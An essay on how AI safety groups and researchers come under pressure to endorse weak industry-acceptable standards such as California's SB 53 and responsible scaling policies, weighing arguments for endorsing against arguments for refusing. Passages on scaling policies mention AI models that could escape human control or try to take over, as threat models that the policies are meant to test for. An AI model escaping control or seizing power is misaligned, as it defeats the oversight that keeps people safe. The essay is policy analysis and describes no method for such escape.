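# Pressure on AI safety organisations and researchers to endorse industry-acceptable standards

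## What safety groups are asked to endorse, and what counts as pressure

AI safety organisations try to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will do large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They cannot pass laws or stop a company from training a model, and much of their influence comes from their reputation. Companies and legislators who want a safety rule to look credible therefore ask them to endorse it. The rule is often weaker than the organisation thinks the danger requires. People in the field disagree about whether to endorse such rules anyway, and about how freely those who do so make that choice.

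Encode Justice, a youth movement, faced a choice of this kind. In 2023 it joined the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, in a letter to congressional leaders that gave "firm support" to federal licensing. The institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* described a scheme in which a developer could not release an advanced system until it had shown that the system was safe and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Two years later California's legislature was considering SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish their safety plans but did not require approval before release. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* recounted, would have made large companies liable for catastrophes their models caused. The group, by then called Encode AI, could support SB 53 or hold out for something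 closer to licensing, and it chose to co-sponsor the bill. In its press release Encode AI (2025) presented SB 53 as a "common-sense consensus" that wrote into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do. The Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, Kleinman (2025), applauded the bill's signing in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, but added that "more work remains".

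A compromise standard is a voluntary policy, code or law that companies or legislators will accept but that is weaker than its backer thinks the risk requires. SB 53 is a compromise standard when measured against the 2023 letter. An endorsement is public support that lends a person's or group's credibility to such a standard. It may be a signature on a coalition letter, like the one in StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*, a quoted statement, or sponsorship, which in California means that an outside group helps to draft a bill and campaigns for it. A seat on a drafting panel also counts, because readers of the finished text will take the members' names as a sign of approval, whatever the members argued during drafting.

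### Who gains from an endorsement

Legislators benefit most visibly from endorsements. While SB 53 waited on the governor's desk, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* quoted eight endorsements of the senator's own bill. They came from academics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, company founders, and the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder. A governor who cannot judge a bill's technical merits can still see who supports it. Support from a company helps even more, because it weakens the argument that the bill will hurt business. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described Anthropic's backing as a big win for Wiener that might help convince Newsom.

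Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Such companies want safety experts to vouch for their practices, and they also care about what a law contains. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the company argued that the bill would stop rivals from dropping their safety commitments to gain an edge. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, includes a less flattering account from a former congressional staffer. The staffer said large companies may like a law that copies what they already do, because they would have to change little to comply and competitors would be forced to match them. A company could support a modest law for either reason, so its support is little evidence of which one applies.

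The people whose names the companies and legislators want have interests of their own:

- Advocacy groups such as Encode AI get a hand in the text, a result to show their supporters, and a reputation among legislators as people one can work with.
- Evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or review a developer's safety claims, benefit when a standard calls for outside testing. They also need access, meaning a developer's permission to see or test its models, staff or documents.
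- Academic researchers get a voice in policy. Many need something from industry as well: Wei and colleagues point out that universities lack the computing power for research on large models, which leaves academics dependent on collaborations with companies.
- Safety staff inside a company can hold their employer to a published commitment when a launch date is close.
- Funders, of which the largest in philanthropy is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), can point to a law or policy as a return on their grants.

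None of these gains is improper, and a good standard would also produce them. But because of them, hardly anyone who endorses a standard is a disinterested judge of it.

### The kinds of standard

Standards that companies set for themselves have the least legal force. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's own published rules on which safeguards dangerous model capabilities require; the general name is "safety framework". Companies also make joint promises, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty companies signed in May 2024. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. That accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

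Panels of experts draft other texts, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Private standard-setting bodies work similarly, and American law often adopts their standards by reference. In an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung urged safety researchers to join these bodies so that good practices would be ready when legislators needed them. They listed the risk of industry capture among the drawbacks, because company employees hold so many of the seats.

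California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier-model law that places limited legal obligations on companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills with company and international standards up to June 2026. It found that the modest bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. In its analysis of SB 53, the California law, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed.

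Endorsing a federal bill can have greater consequences because the bill may preempt state laws, meaning that it cancels or blocks them on the same matter. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the package that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have blocked for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. A group that endorses such a bill also endorses the loss of any state laws it would block, including those not yet passed. Not every federal bill preempts state laws. By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, and according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none would preempt stronger state laws. One would require a licence before release, which is roughly what Encode Justice had asked for in 2023.

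### Pressure and capture

Pressure is any penalty or reward, intended or not, that makes endorsing a standard easier than refusing, regardless of the standard's merits. A threat is pressure, and so is a grant programme whose staff like groups that get on with companies, even if the staff have never thought about endorsements. A standard's merits, such as the lives a bill would save, also make it easier to endorse, but they are reasons to endorse it rather than pressure.

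Sustained pressure can lead to capture, in which a body whose job is to check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests, with or without intent. The academic definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) is narrower. Under that definition, regulation is captured only if it moves repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The book studies government agencies, and requiring intent guards against inferring a plot merely because a company benefited from a rule. Safety groups are in a different position because they depend on donors, access and a small job market, any of which could shift a group's views without anyone at a company planning it. A definition that required intent would exclude those cases.

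Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes a regulation less beneficial but still better for the public than no regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. This matters to anyone deciding whether to sign, because a standard shaped by company lobbying can still be worth having.

Writers on AI disagree about whether companies' influence is more likely to produce rules that burden their rivals or rules that are too weak. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the two groups that gained when American towns banned Sunday liquor sales. In this theory, sincere campaigners make regulation respectable, and company lobbyists then shape the rules to raise their rivals' costs. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed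 in early 2024 feared instead that companies would secure weak rules or none. Most also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured by industry at the time.

### Five reasons for backing a standard one doubts

Suppose a policy analyst wants licensing but backs a transparency bill because she has counted the votes and concluded that licensing will fail this year, leaving nothing as the alternative. If she has been persuaded that the bill is the best available, we would expect her to switch to a licensing bill once one has a real chance, whoever pays her salary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, took a similarly conditional position. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI called the law a good first step for California but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, partly because Congress would find it much harder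 to update than California would. A group can support a text in one setting and oppose it in another without anyone having pressured it.

Groups give other endorsements in exchange for something. For example, an advocacy group might tell a senator that it will support her bill if she adds protection for whistleblowers, then endorse the bill once she does. Comparing the bill's drafts with the date of the endorsement can reveal the exchange, since the support arrives with the clause and should end if the clause is removed. It matters what the group received, because an advisory post for its director, unlike whistleblower protection, would benefit only the director without improving the bill, and so belongs with the rewards described next.

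Suppose an evaluator tests a developer's models under an agreement the developer can end at will. The evaluator's director thinks the developer's new safety framework is thin, but she calls it a welcome step because she expects her team would lose access to the next model if she criticised it. Nobody has threatened her with this penalty. A sign that it explains her support would be that her support changed when the access did, while the framework and the alternatives to it stayed the same. Another would be a difference between what she tells colleagues and what she publishes.

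Selection can produce widespread support without changing anyone's opinion. A foundation might fund ten groups that like to work with companies and turn down ten that do not. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies doing something similar, by supporting people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs, rather than paying them to change their view". What the groups wrote before their first grant would distinguish selection from reward, because under selection the opinion comes before the money. Researchers would also have to look at the rejected applicants, because they cannot detect selection from the funded groups' sincere opinions alone.

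Finally, someone may endorse a standard because they were ordered to. For example, a manager might tell a company's safety researchers that the whole team will sign a statement praising the company's framework, and that refusal will count as misconduct. Unlike the evaluator's director, who was guessing at a penalty, these researchers have been told of one by a manager who can impose it. The decisive evidence would be the instruction itself or a contract term to the same effect. Weaker evidence would be that nearly everyone on the team signed and that people who have since left say something different.

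Sincere agreement counts as persuasion, and an order counts as coercion. Rewards, penalties and selection are incentives, which fall between the two, and a trade over the text of a bill is ordinary bargaining. Little of the research concerns coercion. Wei and colleagues, for example, set aside bribes and private threats as less relevant in the United States. The categories can also blur over time, since an evaluator who has spent three years calling thin frameworks welcome may come to believe it. Wei and colleagues use "cultural capture" for influence through shared backgrounds, personal networks and status, and experts in 7 of their 17 interviews raised status as a channel of company influence. A backer's evident sincerity is therefore evidence that she believes what she says, but it doesn't show how she came to believe it.

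### Reading an endorsement from outside

A group could make the same public statement for any of the five reasons. Persuasion would explain Encode AI's sponsorship of SB 53 well. A stronger bill had died, and that summer the group was leading the opposition to a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, so a modest law that could pass may have looked better than it had in 2023. A sceptic would answer that a movement that had learned what industry will tolerate would also back a bill made of the companies' own promises. The press release is consistent with both explanations.

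The federal package of June 2026 raises the same difficulty. LawAI, a legal think tank, recounts that Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to a bill preempting state laws before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her. The months of negotiation suggest a trade, though her explanation suggests she was persuaded on the merits, and both may be true.

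Published endorsements are also filtered, because a press office has no reason to print the second half of "I support this, but it is too weak". None of the eight people in Wiener's release said that SB 53 fell short, though Newsom, who signed it, said that it "does a little, not enough". One of the eight, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke "in her personal capacity", which means she spoke for herself but doesn't explain her reasons for endorsing the bill.

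Carpenter and Moss require three things before anyone alleges capture: an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and action by the industry that plausibly caused part of the shift. For a safety group, this means knowing what the group would have endorsed on its own judgement, showing that its position moved, and tracing the move to something a company or funder did or offered. Suggestive facts are not enough. Carpenter and Moss cite a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in the industry's favour and took a senior job at a regulated company about a year later. They consider capture plausible in that case but do not treat it as proved. They also accept that such a strict test will miss real cases. That risk is greater for small organisations that keep no public record of their deliberations.

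The dispute over compromise standards depends on three questions. The first is whether the choice to endorse is free. If signing brings money, access and career benefits, a long list of signatures is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, even when every signatory is sincere. The second is whether weak standards lead to strong ones, as people hope when they call a bill a first step, or satisfy the demand for action and prevent better rules. The third is how much harm silence does. Legislators who hear only praise for a standard may conclude that the experts think it sufficient, but an expert who publicly says otherwise may lose the chance to improve it.

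## The case for backing an imperfect standard

The most careful case for backing a standard one thinks too weak was made in autumn 2023, in support of responsible scaling policies. The people who made it agreed with critics that such policies would not be enough. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) introduced the idea that September, published by the evaluator METR under its old name, ARC Evals. Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt such a policy. Earlier that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. People who feared a catastrophe therefore had two proposals to choose between, and companies were willing to accept only the scaling policies.

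If tests show that a model could help a would-be terrorist make a biological weapon, the kind of policy METR wanted would bar the developer from deploying it, even inside the company, unless the developer can reliably stop users from getting that help. If the developer also cannot stop thieves from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), it may not train more capable models until it can. METR hoped that both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could accept this, since the rule halts development only where tests find danger. But the rule depends on the quality of the tests, and METR admitted that the science behind them was very new. It also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It reworded that passage in late October 2023 because readers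 worried that people would think the original meant company policies were a good substitute for regulation.

### The arguments of 2023

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher to whom METR credits much of the idea's content, was most concerned with how company policies would affect regulation. He did not think they could replace it, because some companies would never adopt one, nobody would oversee them adequately, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would volunteer. But he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, because governments could use tests and procedures that had already been tried, and companies would already have conceded in public that serious precautions can be necessary. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies would make regulation harder. The case therefore depended from the start on a political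 forecast, which Christiano based partly on other people's judgment. He wrote that policy was not his field, but that people who knew it better seemed broadly to agree with him.

He thought a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He thought Anthropic's first attempt fell short of that because its tests were rough and its board could approve changes without independent oversight. Even a tenfold cut would leave a good deal of risk, and he thought it fair to complain that a company running a 1% chance of human extinction is not behaving responsibly. A lasting global pause that governments enforced, and that also covered computer hardware, would reduce the risk further. But he expected such a pause to be costly and politically difficult, and did not want it to be the only option.

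In his essay "We're Not Ready", Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) at somewhere between 10% and 90% if companies developed advanced AI soon and on their current course. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause. But he worried about a partial pause, in which some countries stop and others carry on, or large training runs stop while chips pile up, and progress afterwards is faster than it would have been. He saw scaling policies as "a robustly good compromise" with people who did not share his fears. Above all, he wanted companies and governments to accept that a pause might be necessary, after which people could argue about the exact conditions. Readers were still arguing over a passage from the essay in 2026, in the comments under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

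Karnofsky recognised the danger that governments would treat the compromise as sufficient, but argued that a weak standard would do little harm whether political support for strict rules proved strong or weak. If support is strong, governments will treat whatever industry has accepted as a minimum and go beyond it. If it is weak, strict rules would not have been adopted anyway, and industry standards that include conditional pauses are much better than nothing. This argument works only if developers' actions don't affect political support. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that developers help to create or destroy political will by what they tell the public about whether a pause is possible.

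Karnofsky disclosed at the top of the essay that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through his spouse, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His practical recommendation to work with the companies was in line with that interest, although his stated preference for a pause went against it, and neither fact is evidence of whether his argument is sound.

Evan Hubinger went furthest. He worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy, both of which he disclosed. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) he reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. The word "pause" alone gave a legislator nothing to enact. He then sketched how things could go well:

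1. Companies commit to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only once certain safeguards are in place.
2. Governments see the system working and turn it into binding law.
3. For the time being, developers need only show that a model could not take over from humans if it tried, which Hubinger thought careful testing could establish.
4. Once models could, developers must show that they understand a model well enough to know that it would not try. Nobody could do this in 2023, so the early policies should leave an openly empty space for it.
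5. A developer that gets that far without an answer has to stop and work on one.

Hubinger's reasons for optimism were mostly political. He argued that companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they will sign a strict rule that binds only the powerful models of later years. If 80% of an industry has signed, a government can easily see what to do about the other 20%. He also borrowed a point about American presidents, who tend to gain influence from victories in Congress rather than use it up. One reader replied that he would end a pause once scientists knew how to build powerful systems without a large risk of extinction, but that nobody could yet turn that condition into a test. On that view, the pause advocates were vague because the science was vague, and a precise policy would give a false impression of how much anyone knew.

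All three men had helped to develop or promote the policies they were recommending. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, later made a similar but broader claim. He wrote that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks came from dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (then still in draft), company scaling policies, export controls on chips and some technical research. He also wanted people who expected disaster to say so loudly, called the lack of political will the greatest barrier, and noted that public writing about AI risk had influenced many of those working behind the scenes.

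Muehlhauser's job let him see this work unusually well, but also gave him some interest in concluding that it had succeeded. His list is also easier to compile than a list of the stronger rules that a louder campaign might have won, which we would need for comparison. It includes both export controls, which are binding law, and scaling policies, which are promises. Quiet work evidently can produce binding rules, but that doesn't mean the people doing it have to endorse weak ones.

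### Five premises and their weak points

The general case for endorsing a compromise standard needs something like the following premises:

1. A strong standard is out of reach for now.
2. The weak standard does some good even if nothing follows it.
3. It builds institutions and habits that governments can tighten later.
4. Endorsing it buys influence over the text.
5. If safety groups refuse, industry will do the drafting.

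Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger relied mostly on the first three arguments. Influence over the text and control of the drafting matter more for laws and codes, because a company writes its own policy regardless of who endorses it.

Part of the case for backing an imperfect standard is that a strong one may be out of reach. Christiano said he had mostly advocated voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. Karnofsky said a pause coalition would lack people who thought the risks far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who cared more about keeping the United States ahead. One objection is that what counts as realistic depends partly on what respected people call realistic. A legislator who hears from safety experts that licensing is hopeless has one more reason to drop it. A reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out that in October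 2023 Anthropic's chief executive described the company's policy on a podcast as lying between two extremes, one of which was a pause that didn't "make much sense" to him.

Timing makes the premise harder to assess. In a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that scaling policies appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. He was explaining why their designers had expected more help from governments, but a critic could equally take it as evidence that safety groups settled for less just when they might have got more. Karnofsky replies in the same discussion that political will to slow AI down turned out much weaker than he had hoped, and that this counts even more against the plan of demanding an immediate pause. If so, safety groups missed no great opportunity. But nobody campaigned for an immediate pause at full strength, so the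 evidence is indirect.

The best testimony that a weak standard does some good by itself comes from inside a company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, credited the company's policy with a real improvement in resistance to "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give forbidden help, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and they did so because the goal had been publicly declared. He was unsure that the result had been worth the effort.

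Critics worry that a weak standard gets people to stop pushing for a stronger one. Habryka and Greenblatt (2023) debated an example in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*. Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels but put off writing the tests and safeguards for the fourth level, at which a model might escape human control. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave about a 60% chance that the company would write tests and some fairly specific safeguards within two years, provided its models had not reached the third level by then. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, roughly agreed with the number but was alarmed by the other 40%. In those cases, Anthropic would have won the support of leading safety researchers, and eased the pressure on itself, by promising to write the important part later and never doing so.

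One argument for backing a modest standard is that governments can tighten it later. Anthropic's leadership has argued for this sequence more explicitly than anyone. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) called company policies a prototype for regulation and hoped governments would take the best parts of each. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. He wrote that the transparency laws his company had supported, including SB 53, were meant to gather evidence that legislators could later use to design precise rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted governments to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, which goes much further than publishing a safety plan. Anthropic's example shows that supporters of a modest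 standard can later push for a stronger one, but not that the modest laws made stronger ones easier to pass.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued that policymakers find it far easier to require what companies already do, because they care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry. He thought much of the most promising regulation that had passed, or nearly passed, amounted to requiring companies to have something like a scaling policy. This supports the idea that voluntary practice shapes law. But if law follows practice, companies that stop improving their practices also hold back the law. Karnofsky granted that nothing had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

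A voluntary policy can also get looser. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly on the grounds that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger wrote that the original plan had depended on turning the policies into regulation, that this was now "extremely unlikely", and that people should put less weight on the plan. The three federal proposals before Congress by December had not become law, but they suggest that his pessimism may have reflected the time when he wrote as much as his earlier optimism did.

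A group that helps to draft a bill it backs can get a clause added or a loophole closed, and Hubinger's point about presidents suggests that such wins accumulate. But this influence depends on the group being able to withhold its support. Once it has signed, or everyone knows that it will, the sponsor has little reason to make concessions to it. In the 2023 debate, Habryka feared that this was happening to the whole field. He said that AI companies already employed a majority of the people working on AI safety, and that within a few years so many careers would depend on getting along with those companies that nobody would be able to withdraw an endorsement that had turned out to be a mistake. If he was right, a group that endorses early to gain influence may lose that influence because it can no longer withhold its support.

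The absence of safety groups is a real loss on private standard-setting bodies, where company employees already hold so many seats. But a group can refuse to endorse a text and still publish a critique, testify against a clause or circulate a better draft. Christiano himself welcomed criticism that identified concrete ways in which scaling policies fail, because it would push developers to improve and show policymakers why they needed stricter rules. The argument that refusing to endorse a standard leaves the drafting to others is most convincing for closed panels, where only members see the drafts, and much less so for a bill that anyone can read and oppose in a public hearing.

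### Putting numbers on the choice

The premises pull against each other, and a simple calculation shows where the balance tips. The numbers here are illustrative and measure nothing real.

Let S be the value of a strong standard and W the value of a weak one, with no standard worth zero. Let q1 be the chance that a strong standard follows if the weak one passes, and q0 the chance if the weak one fails. An endorsement raises the weak standard's chance of passing by e and loses the endorser credibility worth C, on the same scale as S and W.

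If the weak standard passes, the world ends up with S with probability q1 and otherwise keeps W, which is worth W + q1(S − W) on average. If it fails, the average is q0·S. The difference between the two is what passing the weak standard is worth, and an endorsement contributes a fraction e of it. So a group should endorse if

e × [W + q1(S − W) − q0·S] > C

With S = 100, W = 15 and q0 = 0.20, the result depends on q1. If q1 is 0.15, the bracket is 15 + 12.75 − 20 = 7.75, so the weak standard is worth having even though it makes a strong one somewhat less likely. If q1 is 0.05, the bracket is 15 + 4.25 − 20 = −0.75, so the world would be better off without the weak standard. The bracket is zero when q1 is about 0.059.

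That break-even point is lower than many people would guess. The weak standard can cut the chance of a strong one from 20% to 6% and still be worth passing, because it delivers its 15 points now. Christiano's condition was stricter than this, since he had reservations about any policy that made regulation harder, which roughly means any case where q1 is below q0. The answer is sensitive to q0, however:

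| Chance of a strong standard if the weak one fails (q0) | Chance needed if the weak one passes (q1) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | any |
| 0.20 | above 0.059 |
| 0.30 | above 0.176 |
| 0.40 | above 0.294 |

If a strong standard is worth 100 points and a weak one 15, a 10% chance of the strong standard is worth only 10 points, so backing the weak one is better even if it rules out anything stronger. Someone who puts the chance at 40% has reason to back the weak standard only if they believe it would leave most of that chance intact.

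Both cases in Karnofsky's argument fit the formula. If political support is strong, governments go further whether or not the weak standard passes, so q1 equals q0, and with both at 0.20 the bracket is 12. If support is weak, q0 is close to zero and the bracket is at least 15. Problems arise only in the case he left out, where a strong standard had some chance and passing the weak one used up the demand for it.

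### Where people put different numbers

Nearly everyone in the 2023 debate gave W some positive value. Habryka, the sceptic, was "pretty sold" on companies keeping an up-to-date document of their scaling and safety plans, and Greenblatt thought even a wildly unsafe policy would be progress, because people could then argue about something concrete. Their main worries about endorsement were about other things.

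This argument has one serious exception. Karnofsky explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks risk can be reduced bit by bit. Others believe that only safety measures far beyond anything companies now plan would prevent a disaster, and that anything less changes almost nothing. For them W is near zero, so having a weak standard now has almost no value in itself. It is worth passing only if it makes a strong standard more likely, which means q1 must be higher than q0.

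Most of the disagreement is about whether voluntary policies make good regulation more or less likely. Christiano and Hubinger expected them to make it more likely, while a critic who thinks legislators will treat these policies as sufficient expects the reverse. Three years of events have not settled the question. In the 2026 comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argued that governments had shown less appetite for rules triggered by dangerous capabilities than for more direct limits, such as caps on the computing power companies may use in training. Karnofsky answered that he had seen roughly no appetite for such limits. Both were looking at the same record of bills, but they disagreed about which approach had failed worse.

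People who have spent years on the question are not much closer to an answer. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), the grantmaker Muehlhauser found "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals do more good than harm, after hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field. They did not even agree on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk. Anyone who puts a confident figure on q1 or q0 is claiming to know more than that group did. This uncertainty weakens the case for refusing to endorse as well as the case for endorsing, because both rely on a forecast.

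The credibility an endorser loses by signing, C, gets less attention than it should. In the formula, e multiplies the benefit of the weak standard but not C, so an endorser loses C whether or not the endorsement makes any difference. Suppose a group's support raises a bill's chance of passing by five percentage points. At a q1 of 0.15, that is worth about 0.39, so a loss of 0.5 would already be too much. The same loss would be small next to the gain of more than 2.3 for a group whose support raised the bill's chances by 30 percentage points. The twentieth signature on a coalition letter is therefore hard to justify if the signer loses any credibility at all. A famous expert's signature is worth more, but the expert probably has more credibility to lose.

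An endorsement can be worth more when a group bargains over the text. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing whatever the group does, and its sponsor will add a clause that raises W from 15 to 18 in exchange for the group's support. With q1 at 0.15, the clause adds 2.55 points if the bill passes, or about 1.5 on average, which is four times what the five-point push was worth. The strongest reason to endorse may often be what the group can get in exchange, so it should settle the clause before it announces its support.

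The size of C depends on what the group says when it signs. Critics argue that a signature that conceals serious doubts misleads everyone who relies on it, and that a group caught doing this loses trust it will need later. Greenblatt suggested that people withhold full endorsement, for instance by telling Anthropic they were waiting for its fourth-level safeguards. Habryka replied that he could do that, but that the people whose opinions counted would increasingly be those who had not withheld endorsement. Stating doubts publicly reduces C but may also reduce e, because a sponsor who wants unqualified praise may have less use for a supporter who calls the bill too weak.

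## The case for refusing and saying what one believes

Endorsers who keep quiet about their doubts risk their own credibility. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two critics of scaling policies who worked at the AI company Conjecture, thought this silence did more harm to everyone else. They wanted an immediate stop to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused many people in AI safety of wanting the same thing and not admitting it.

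Leahy and Alfour had discussed a halt with investors, politicians and safety researchers, and kept hearing that stopping would be best but was infeasible, so one should push for something feasible. These people argued that politicians take only a limited range of ideas seriously (the "Overton window"), and that anyone who asked for more would lose their attention on feasible proposals too. They concluded that it was wise to be tactical about what one says, short of outright lying. Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

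Leahy and Alfour complained that people who privately thought a saner world would stop were much louder about their support for scaling policies. So when the two asked for a halt, listeners told them that most of the field disagreed. They thought Amodei made this worse by dismissing a pause as an extreme, as did METR by describing its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. On their account, experts who felt trapped by the Overton window helped keep it narrow, because their silence made anyone who did speak look more eccentric.

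If that is right, people might stay silent even though they would all be better off if everyone spoke. Suppose fifty respected researchers each favour a halt. Anyone who says so alone may lose meetings and invitations, but if all fifty said so in the same week, none would look odd. Leahy and Alfour wanted large institutions such as Open Philanthropy to go first, and admitted that whoever speaks early takes a personal loss. Their argument is therefore better advice for a leader or a funder, whose example others will follow, than for a junior analyst.

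Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence". On the same day, Christiano published a post saying that a lasting global pause would reduce risk more than scaling policies would. He had written it the week before because several people had asked what he thought, and he did not believe he had ever hidden his views. The episode partly supports both sides. A prominent supporter of scaling policies thought a pause could be safer, and many people evidently hadn't known. But unlike Leahy and Alfour, he thought a pause in the West alone might do as much harm as good.

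### What the minimum wage reply rescues

In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter compared advocating scaling policies to campaigning for a minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is honest unless they elsewhere misrepresent their preference for $20. Similarly, someone can believe that a perfect society would pause and still think it makes more sense to advocate scaling policies in this one. The commenter also thought that "lying" was the wrong word for staying quiet, and that Leahy and Alfour had chosen it to put their opponents on the defensive.

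The case for saying what one believes does not count against people who campaign for their second choice and have told the public their first. Karnofsky had written that he would pause if it were up to him. Encode AI had signed a letter supporting federal licensing in 2023, so anyone who looked it up could see that SB 53 was less than the group had once asked for.

The reply doesn't defend people who never mention the $20, and Leahy and Alfour complained that most didn't. A harder case is the researcher who mentions it once, on a forum that legislators don't read, and then praises the $15 in every meeting and press release. That researcher hasn't lied, but most listeners will misunderstand what the researcher thinks. To avoid the charge, a campaigner would have to state their preference for the $20 to the legislators whose votes they want.

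The comparison also fails in a way that favours Leahy and Alfour. Everyone expects a trade union to want more than it asks for, and legislators can work out what $15 an hour would buy. Few legislators can judge how dangerous an AI model is, so they may judge the danger by the size of the request. If a respected researcher asks only for annual reports, legislators can reasonably infer that the researcher thinks these are roughly enough. Even an honest campaign for $15 can hurt the people asking for $20 if it calls their demand extreme. A campaigner can avoid this by arguing for $15 on its merits without commenting on the $20 demand.

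Some of the people accused of hiding their views may have disagreed with Leahy and Alfour. One reader asked whether most staff at Open Philanthropy or on company safety teams believed that all AGI progress should stop and that the chance of everyone dying was otherwise above 10%. Another reader thought scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well. People with that view prefer the policies to a halt on the merits. A norm that treated their silence about a halt as concealment would punish them for a sincere opinion.

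A third commenter drew a comparison with climate change. The commenter thought scientists had helped the cause by saying publicly that warming was a real risk, but that pressing them to say that shrinking the economy would solve it had done harm. Applied to AI, this suggests a more defensible norm than the one Leahy and Alfour proposed. Experts should be frank about how large they think the danger is and whether the standard they are asked to endorse would deal with it. They can do that without calling for a halt, which depends on political and economic judgments that they may be no better at than anyone else.

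### Whether frankness works

Leahy and Alfour thought people should be honest about AI even if honesty raised the chance of disaster. Nate Soares doubted that anyone had to choose between honesty and avoiding disaster. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that people who state their fears plainly get a better hearing than people who soften them, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief. He described a dinner at which he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a greater worry,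 and that this could start within three years.

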